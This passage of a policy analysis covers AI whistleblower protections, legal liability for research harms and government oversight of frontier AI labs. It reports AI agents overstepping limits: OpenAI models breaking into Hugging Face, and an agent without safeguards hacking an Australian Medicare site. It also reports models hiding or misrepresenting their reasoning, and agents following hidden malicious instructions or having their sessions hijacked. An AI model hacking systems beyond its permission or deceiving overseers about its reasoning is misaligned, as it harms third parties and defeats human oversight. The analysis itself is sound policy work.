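California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but not those who report a lawful danger, and it does not cover contractors. New York's law is broader on both points. Federal securities rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting possible fraud on investors, and since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its employees have also had the stronger protections that apply at listed companies. But these federal rules help mainly when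 a company has misled its investors, and a company that honestly discloses a risk before taking it may have broken no law.

Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had seen the danger beforehand and warned the government.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 partly closes the gap by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not punish them for reporting it or use contracts to stop them. The employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

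The definition of a catastrophic risk is demanding. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a huge cyberattack directed by a person would qualify. An employee would therefore have to estimate the casualties before knowing whether it was safe to report the risk.

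SB 53 gives this protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include everyone who works on computer security, or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who trains models and notices something frightening might not be covered. Early drafts of the bill were broader, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, and staff at outside evaluators. It also doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even in an emergency.

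However, any employee can report a large developer under California's general law for breaking its own safety framework or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, because both are now illegal. An employee who reports that a company skipped a test its framework requires no longer has to prove that anyone was in danger.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under the law, an employee has to show only that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it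 would have dismissed the employee anyway. However, the executive's child-safety concerns would probably not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. But if only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may easily guess who wrote a report. LawAI also notes that the state can fine an employer $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for companies this large. A lawsuit by the employee would deter retaliation more.

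### The federal bill

Six US senators from both parties, led by Grassley, introduced a broader measure, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, on 15 May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide, whether or not they worked on safety, and would have no casualty threshold. They could report a breach of federal law, a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

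The bill has not become law. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and will lapse with this Congress in early January. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, so the company might defeat the claim by pointing to a token response. They also want explicit protection for employees' shares and immigration status. A researcher whose visa depends on the employer might have to leave the country after losing the job, which back pay would not fix. The bill also does not cover outside evaluators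 whom the developer does not pay. METR's staff inside Anthropic, for example, would probably have no claim against Anthropic if it punished them for giving a warning.

### The request at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Google DeepMind employees were asking management to remove a non-disparagement clause that applies even after they leave. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One told the newspaper that the public deserved to know about such a fast-changing technology.

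Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company had begun dropping the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee answered that a clause the company could not enforce must be there "to basically intimidate people". Google could resolve this by releasing existing staff from the clause in writing, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees in 2024.

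British law already limits such clauses. It protects workers who disclose information because they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest, even if no law has been broken. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void. Workers can tell their employer or an appropriate regulator, and in limited circumstances the press. DeepMind's London staff are therefore in a stronger position than many of their American colleagues. But the law would probably not protect a former employee who simply argued in an interview that Google was moving too fast.

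Some people speak out anyway. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes sending the lab's chief executive a proposal about military uses of AI. The proposal went to senior policy staff but, by the researcher's account, got no further before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon.

### Why employers want confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep secrets. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's AI technology while secretly working with Chinese firms. A well-meaning employee could also reveal how to get round a model's safeguards, or expose private data about users. Staff may see only part of the evidence, and colleagues may be less frank in meetings if they expect to be quoted in the press.

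It can be hard to tell a security measure from a reprisal. In January 2021 Google locked the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell out of its network. It said an account had taken thousands of files and shared them with outsiders, according to Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru. A company has to investigate a leak of that size whoever is responsible, but her colleagues could easily have taken the lockout as a warning to keep quiet.

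These reasons justify confidentiality agreements, especially if staff can take secrets to a regulator who will protect them. They are much weaker reasons for non-disparagement agreements, because a company can forbid employees to reveal its methods and still let them call it reckless.

### The warnings of November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They also said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.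 Several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also mentioned that, to improve security, it had delayed training a model. Dario Amodei announced the delay publicly six days later.

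Two dozen people cannot show how common a view is at companies with thousands of staff, and some may not have worked there. Still, the companies did not deny the main claim, and senior figures at both had publicly expressed similar worries about the pace of development. No American law on company employees clearly protects someone who tells a reporter about a danger that breaks no law, so the sources had to rely on anonymity, which prevented readers from judging how much each person had seen.

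### The same concern in six jobs

Suppose an employee believes that a project could kill hundreds of people, although it breaks no law.

| Employee | Whom they may tell | Main protection | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, unclassified work | Inspector general, special counsel, Congress, usually the press | Whistleblower Protection Act | Years of litigation to get the job back |
| Federal agency, classified work | Inspector general, in some cases the special counsel or Congress | The same act, or separate rules for intelligence staff | Loss of clearance, and prosecution for telling the press |
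| University or firm, on a federal grant or contract | Inspector general, Congress, contract officials, responsible managers | Laws on federal contractors and grant holders | Dismissal, with no protection for telling the press |
| AI company in California, safety role | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | SB 53, if the risk is "catastrophic" | Loss of job and future shares, and a lawsuit for going public |
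| AI company in California, other role | No protected route for a lawful danger under state law | Very little, unless the company has federal contracts | Dismissal, and a lawsuit for revealing secrets |
| Google DeepMind, London | Employer, appropriate regulator, in limited cases the press | British whistleblowing law | A long tribunal case and a damaged career |

Federal contracts could be an important source of legal protection for AI company staff outside safety roles. Congress protected contractors' employees who report a public danger, and did not expressly require that the danger come from the government's own project. An engineer at an AI company that sells to the Pentagon might therefore be protected when warning about a commercial model. But this argument is untested, and an engineer who relied on it would risk a job and perhaps millions of dollars in shares.

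## Who is held responsible when research causes harm

People harmed by a company's research can sue the company. Those harmed by an American government agency's research will often lose in court and have to hope that politicians punish the agency instead.

### How politicians punish an agency

Congress can cut an agency's funding, ban a programme by law or call the director to a public hearing. The president can dismiss the director. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can publish embarrassing reports. An agency can punish those it funds to do research, mainly by withdrawing the money.

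These sanctions seldom reach the person who ran the experiment. A DARPA programme manager, for instance, may have left the agency before anyone notices the harm. Since 1988 US law has also shielded federal employees from most negligence suits over their work, so a victim has to sue the government.

Punishment over Project AGILE, ARPA's classified programme in Vietnam, came late and was mild. William Godel, the agency's deputy director, ran it "as his own covert operations shop", a description quoted by Windham and Van Atta. AGILE brought the AR-15, a light rifle, to Vietnam for jungle fighting and tested herbicides that strip the leaves from trees. The Air Force began spraying herbicides in January 1962, and over nine years it used about 18 million gallons on an estimated 20% of South Vietnam's jungles, according to an official history by Buckingham. ARPA's research helped to start the campaign,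 though the agency did not decide to spray on that scale.

In 1965 a court convicted Godel of offences involving government money. The charges did not concern the research's effects on people in Vietnam. A later director, Steven Lukasik, considered AGILE "an embarrassment" and closed it in the 1970s, moving parts of it to a new office. The closure helped the agency recover but gave nothing to the people harmed by the research.

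### What survived of Total Information Awareness

Congress acted much faster against Total Information Awareness. DARPA had set up an office for the program in January 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. He wanted to find signs of terrorist plots in records of travel, purchases, bank transactions and medical treatment.

In February 2003 Congress suspended the programme's funding until DARPA explained how it would protect privacy. DARPA sent its report in May and changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name. In September Congress ended the programme. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, barred spending on the programme, the components DARPA had developed for it, and "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government.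 Congress also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately, but allowed four of its projects to continue, including one on early signs of disease outbreaks.

But the ban exempted counterterrorism software described in a secret annex and funded from the intelligence budget. Agencies could use it only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

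*Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that the surviving work included some of Poindexter's 18 projects on finding links between people and events, which were among the most contentious parts of the programme. Congressional officials would not say which projects had survived. Shane Harris of the *National Journal* later traced two of them to a research office at NSA headquarters. He said in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that the core system had become "Basketball" and a set of analysis tools "Topsail", with some of the same contractors. At a Senate hearing in 2006, Ron Wyden, who had helped to close the programme, asked whether its projects continued elsewhere. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

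The law may still have protected Americans by limiting where agencies could use the tools. Harris could not establish whether the NSA had used them on Americans' calls and emails, and outsiders had no way to check. The sanction hurt some contractors more than it hurt the government. The president of one firm, Cycorp, told Sniffen that the closure had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in its budget.

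The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), appeared in December, more than two months after Congress had cut the program's funding. The auditors found no breach of privacy, but they found that senior officials had at first provided limited oversight and that DARPA had not assessed the effects on privacy, though no firm rule required it to. DARPA argued that it was not responsible for privacy in real use, because its experiments used artificial data or intelligence that other agencies had gathered in the normal way. The same reasoning would excuse almost any agency that develops technology for others to use.

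### The 2026 audit of military AI

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Defense Department's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

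The Pentagon set itself 64 tasks in 2022 and had not finished 29 of them by April 2026. GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI project each. Four replied that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department has at least 378 such projects, so ten answers are weak evidence about the rest.

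The staff shortage partly reflects the department's priorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a January 2026 strategy that puts speed first and calls for responsible AI to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In August 2025, the department had also made its chief AI office report to the official who oversees research and engineering, including DARPA, instead of to the deputy secretary.

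GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed by email. By May 2026, it had still not carried out some of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staff and coordination, so GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering it to carry them out.

An auditor can force an agency to hand over records but not to change its behaviour. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, GAO can sue an agency that withholds documents and can subpoena some records from contractors. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The agency must tell Congress what it has done or plans to do about a recommendation within 180 days, which for the October review means by 12 April 2027.

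The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) explains that neither GAO nor an inspector general can make an agency act. GAO has more than 5,000 recommendations outstanding, but it has found that agencies carry out about 75% of its recommendations within four years. That is a good record for nonbinding advice, although AI can change a lot in four years.

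### Why suing the government is hard

Under the doctrine of *sovereign immunity*, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows suits over negligence by federal employees. The Act excludes harm abroad and harm from wartime combat. It also rules out *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault. A university scientist with an NIH grant is not a federal employee, so a victim normally has to sue the university. State universities often have some immunity of their own.

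The exception that matters most for research protects "discretionary functions". A court asks whether the official had a choice, and whether it was the sort of choice that involves public policy, such as weighing safety against military need. If both are true, the government is immune even if the official chose badly.

In September 1950 the US military released *Serratia* bacteria, which it believed were harmless, near San Francisco to see how a biological attack might spread. Edward Nevin, a hospital patient in the city, died of a *Serratia* infection that November. His family sued after the test became public in the 1970s. An appeals court ruled against the family in 1983 because the government was immune from suits over discretionary decisions, including its choice of bacterium and place. The trial judge had also doubted that the military's bacteria killed Nevin.

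In 1984 a judge found the government liable for ten cases of cancer among people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 1987, again because of the discretionary function exception. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, nearly 40 years after the tests began.

A victim's suit against the government has a better chance if an official broke a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had infected their baby, because they alleged that NIH had licensed it without test data the rules required. This gives agencies an incentive to write vague safety rules, because strict ones make them easier to sue. California gives AI companies the same incentive by fining them for breaking their own frontier safety frameworks.

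### When contractors share the protection

A contractor can sometimes use the government's immunity as a defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued the manufacturer over the design of its escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.

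The makers of Agent Orange, the best-known herbicide of the Vietnam War, benefited from this rule. In 1984 they paid $180 million to settle claims by American veterans, without admitting liability. Other veterans sued later, and an appeals court ruled in 2008 that the defence protected the companies.

Most advanced research fits the rule poorly. DARPA usually sets a goal and lets the contractor decide how to reach it, so the contractor could rarely show that the government had approved a precise design. For unusually hazardous defence work, however, the government can agree in the contract to cover the contractor's losses.

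British law gives the government less protection. Since 1947 people have been able to sue it for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer. But many victims of a 2007 accident got no compensation. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, where the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial shared a drainage system. Investigators suspected leaking drains but could not determine whose virus had escaped. Farmers whose animals stayed healthy sued both organisations over the money they lost when officials banned the movement of livestock. The High Court rejected their claim in 2009 because English negligence law does not usually cover purely financial losses.

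### What a victim can claim from a company

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Each step is harder with a new technology. Courts have no settled standard of care for training a frontier AI model, and the company holds the records that would show carelessness. If a criminal used the model to do the damage, the company will argue that the criminal caused it.

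Product liability is often easier to prove because it focuses on defects in the product. It is less clear whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026.

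Neither approach helps much when a company loses control of a model it has not released, because there is no product on the market. The victim has to rely mainly on negligence, or on an old rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. No court has settled whether training an AI model counts as such an activity.

### Fines, investors and reputation

Regulators can punish a company before anyone proves an injury in court, but most fines under American frontier AI laws are small. New York's RAISE Act will match California's limit of $1 million for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later violations. In 2025, Alphabet spent $1 million on research and development about every nine minutes. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

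Losing permission to operate can cost a company more than any fine. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging, and the chief executive resigned. Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

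Investors punished Cruise because the accident threatened its business. They would have less reason to react if the victims were far away and the product kept selling. A week of bad press may have little effect on a private company with a few patient backers.

### OpenAI's breach of an Australian government site

In June 2026 an OpenAI research agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

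| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent without the usual safeguards, asked to research medical spending, hacks the site and retrieves non-public data |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
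| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 23 November | The government releases the messages to parliament |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of earlier test and training runs, then took at least 29 days to report it. The Australian government was slow too, since the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

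Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A prosecution would probably be difficult because hacking offences generally require that a person intended to get access without permission, and the agent is not a person. However, Australian law lets prosecutors establish a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would have to argue that running agents without safeguards on internet-connected systems amounted to such a culture.

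A civil suit would recover little, since the damage seems to have been small. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new safety measures, the privacy association IAPP reported (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By 1 December the breach had led to a government taskforce, a rapid review by several agencies and more momentum for an AI safety law in 2027. The main consequence for OpenAI may therefore be a stricter law.

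### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency confirmed the investigation to CBS News (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 30 September 2026). On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

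Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). As far as is publicly known, the FTC is still gathering evidence. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC's main power is over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company that called its models safe while hiding serious incidents might have deceived its customers. An escaped research model is harder to fit into this law because its victims may not be consumers. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government, for example, was harmed as an OpenAI customer.

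The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it negotiates an order that can last 20 years, then seeks more than $50,000 for each violation of it. It can also demand more drastic remedies, as in 2021, when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. An order to delete a frontier model would hurt a company far more than any of the American fines, but the FTC would need to show that the company had built the model through unlawful conduct.

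### Why a firm may take a risk that society should refuse

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project would earn a firm $200 million and society as a whole, including the firm, would gain $500 million. The project also has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage.

The expected damage is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is twice the benefit, so on average society would lose $500 million and should refuse the project.

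Now suppose the firm has assets of $100 billion. It cannot pay more than it owns, and the law does not make its shareholders pay the rest. It therefore expects to pay at most 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. This leaves an expected profit of $100 million, and the firm goes ahead.

| Who decides | Benefit counted | Expected damage counted | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 million | $1 billion | −$500 million | Refuse |
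| Firm with $100 billion | $200 million | $100 million | +$100 million | Proceed |
| Firm with $1 trillion | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | Refuse |
| Immune agency | Value to its mission | Nothing | Positive | Proceed, unless something else stops it |

Economists call the first firm "judgment-proof". It also has too little reason to take precautions. If it could halve the risk for $80 million, doing so would prevent $500 million in expected damage but save the firm only $50 million in expected payments, so the firm would not take the precaution.

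The calculation makes the legal system look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the victims always win. If they won only half the time, the firm's expected payment would fall to $50 million. But executives may be more careful than the expected payment alone would make them, because a disaster could end their careers or kill everyone, including them.

An agency with full immunity expects to pay no damages, however large the danger. Removing its immunity would help victims but might not restrain the agency much, because the Treasury usually pays such judgments from a separate fund rather than the agency's budget. The agency might still refuse a dangerous project if its leaders care about the public, if reviewers can block it, or if Congress learns of it in time. None of these checks worked for about a decade in the case of Project AGILE.

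### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability for dangerous research, victims would not have to prove what a secretive laboratory should have done differently. But strict liability would not change the firm's decision in the example, because that firm already has to pay whenever there is a disaster, and the problem is that it cannot pay enough.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a solution to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a disaster it could not have paid for, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. Suppose the same project has a 10% chance of a minor accident that does $10 million in damage. The firm's expected payment for the disaster is $900 million too low, so the court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages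 when the minor accident happens, since 10% of $9 billion is $900 million.

A penalty of 900 times the damage would probably not survive an appeal, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and AI experts' estimates of such chances differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

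Another objection is that full liability could stop worthwhile research. If the chance of disaster in the example were 0.03%, the expected damage would be $300 million and society would gain a net $200 million on average. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would still refuse, because it receives only $200 million of the benefit. Public subsidies could correct this, but then taxpayers would be paying firms to take risks.

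Compulsory insurance deals more directly with a firm's limited assets. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion, and the firm would drop the project. Partial cover would have this effect only if it exceeded $100 billion. With $50 billion of cover, the firm would still go ahead, because it would pay a premium of about $50 million and expect to lose $100 million of its own. Insurers might also inspect laboratories and offer lower prices to careful ones.

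No insurer is likely to offer that much. Insurers base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. A company might also become less careful once an insurer had agreed to pay.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Since 1957 American law has required reactor owners to carry insurance, and it now makes them share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. Together these arrangements would provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount because companies would not build reactors without a limit. Victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for the rest, as people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests did.

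## Government contracts with, and oversight of, private laboratories

The US government buys AI from companies whose research it worries about. As a customer, it can ask for things that no law requires, such as incident reports or a look at an unreleased model, but it can also come to depend on these companies.

### What comes with the money

A federal agency can pay for research in three main ways. A 1977 law requires it to use a *grant* to support work that benefits the public and a *procurement contract* to buy something for the government's own use. It can also use an *other transaction*, an agreement in which the two sides can negotiate most of the terms.

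| | Grant | Procurement contract | Other transaction for a prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | Standing rules, such as NIH's on genetic engineering | Whatever the contract specifies, plus standard clauses on protecting sensitive data | Mostly whatever the parties negotiate |
| Records | Keep for three years after the final financial report, open to government auditors | Usually keep for three years after final payment, with audit rights that vary | Open to the Government Accountability Office if payments exceed $5 million, with exceptions |
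| Patents | Recipient can own them, and the government can use the invention free | Much the same | Negotiable |
| Software and data | Government can use what the grant produced | Government's rights depend on who paid for development | Negotiable |

Some safety rules apply under all three, including the Common Rule on research on human subjects and the July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research. No equivalent rule covers AI, so an agency that wants an AI company to test for dangerous behaviour has to write that requirement into the agreement.

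The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 sets the rules for patents on publicly funded inventions and lets an agency force the owner of such an invention to license it to others. Agencies did not use that power for more than four decades. A defence agency that pays for all the development of a piece of software can generally use and share it as it likes. If the agency buys commercial software, it normally gets the same licence as other customers, with no right to see how the company made the software.

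In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transactions" for prototypes. The Pentagon could have asked for safety records in return, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether it did.

Even strict terms would have a limited effect on these companies' research. The money pays for military versions of models that the companies develop with their own funds, so a condition on the prototype would not normally cover training the next model. The government's bargaining position may also weaken over time. If a prototype succeeds and the first award was competitive, the Pentagon can order full production without inviting new bids, and by then its staff may rely on the product.

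### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. It wanted software that would pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google worked on the project as a subcontractor, and most of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

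The protest changed Google's policy for several years but did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of intelligence work, became the main supplier. Its Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract for it in 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Vincent reports that in May 2026 Google and seven other companies agreed to put their AI on the military's classified networks "for lawful operational use".

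Anthropic was not among the eight. Palantir had offered Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since late 2024, under Anthropic's acceptable use rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Vincent described the dispute as still unresolved in October.

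Under a usage policy of this kind, the seller sets a safety rule for the government, which is roughly the reverse of a funding condition. The rule lasts only while the government cannot easily replace the seller. The Pentagon had less need to compromise because it had eight other suppliers.

### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) connects the deaths to the military's use of Maven, but much of what happened remains uncertain.

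| Question | What is known or claimed | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Did a strike hit the school? | Yes, and about 120 children died | Established |
| How heavily did the military use Maven? | It helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Reported by *Newsweek* |
| What went wrong? | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI | Reported by news organisations citing US officials |
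| Was Palantir's software at fault? | Palantir says there is no evidence that it was | Denied |
| Was Claude part of Maven at the time? | Yes, according to press reports | Reported |
| Did Claude play a part in this strike? | Anthropic's chief executive says he does not know | Unknown |
| What did the Pentagon's own inquiry find? | It had released no findings by 26 November | Unknown |

Palantir's denial, reported in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), does not rule out the officials' account. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old map that labels a school as a military building. Whoever failed to update the intelligence would then be mainly at fault, though a system that speeds up targeting gives people less time to notice the error.

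Dario Amodei told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. That may be true even if the human does little to review the target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams would have worked at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon holds the records of who checked the target and when, which would answer the question.

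The families are unlikely to win compensation in an American court, since the government is immune from suits over harm abroad or in combat. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court gave similar protection to contractors that take part in combat operations under military command. Palantir would probably rely on that ruling, and Anthropic could try to. A company that supplies a model through another supplier for use on a secret network may also be unable to investigate. This would explain why Amodei does not know what Claude did, but it also means that the company that best understands the model cannot learn from a possible failure.

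### Government tests of unreleased models

Two government bodies test frontier models before the public can use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science ministry. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model. Most leading developers have cooperated, partly because the testers have expertise in weapons and codebreaking that companies lack. But Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model in September 2026.

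In June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable AI models. He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier draft, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, emphasises that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

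The testers publish some of their results, and do so more freely when the developer is not a partner. In September 2025 CAISI published a long report on China's DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and test. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Readers usually learn about problems in unreleased American models from the developer, often in a few paragraphs of a document released at launch.

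When government testers find a problem, they tell the company, and the company decides what to do. This can work well. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found a way to take control of a ChatGPT agent's session that worked about half the time, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw within one business day. Such flaws are easy to repair, and no company wants them. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would test this arrangement much more severely, because the testers could not delay the launch. The European Commission, by contrast, has had legal power since August 2026 to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if necessary, order its withdrawal.

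American officials still have some power. They can warn the public or stop buying from the company, and the request to pause research on cryptography suggests that asking privately can have considerable effect. But a company can't plan for private pressure as it can for a published rule, and outsiders can't see whether officials apply that pressure fairly.

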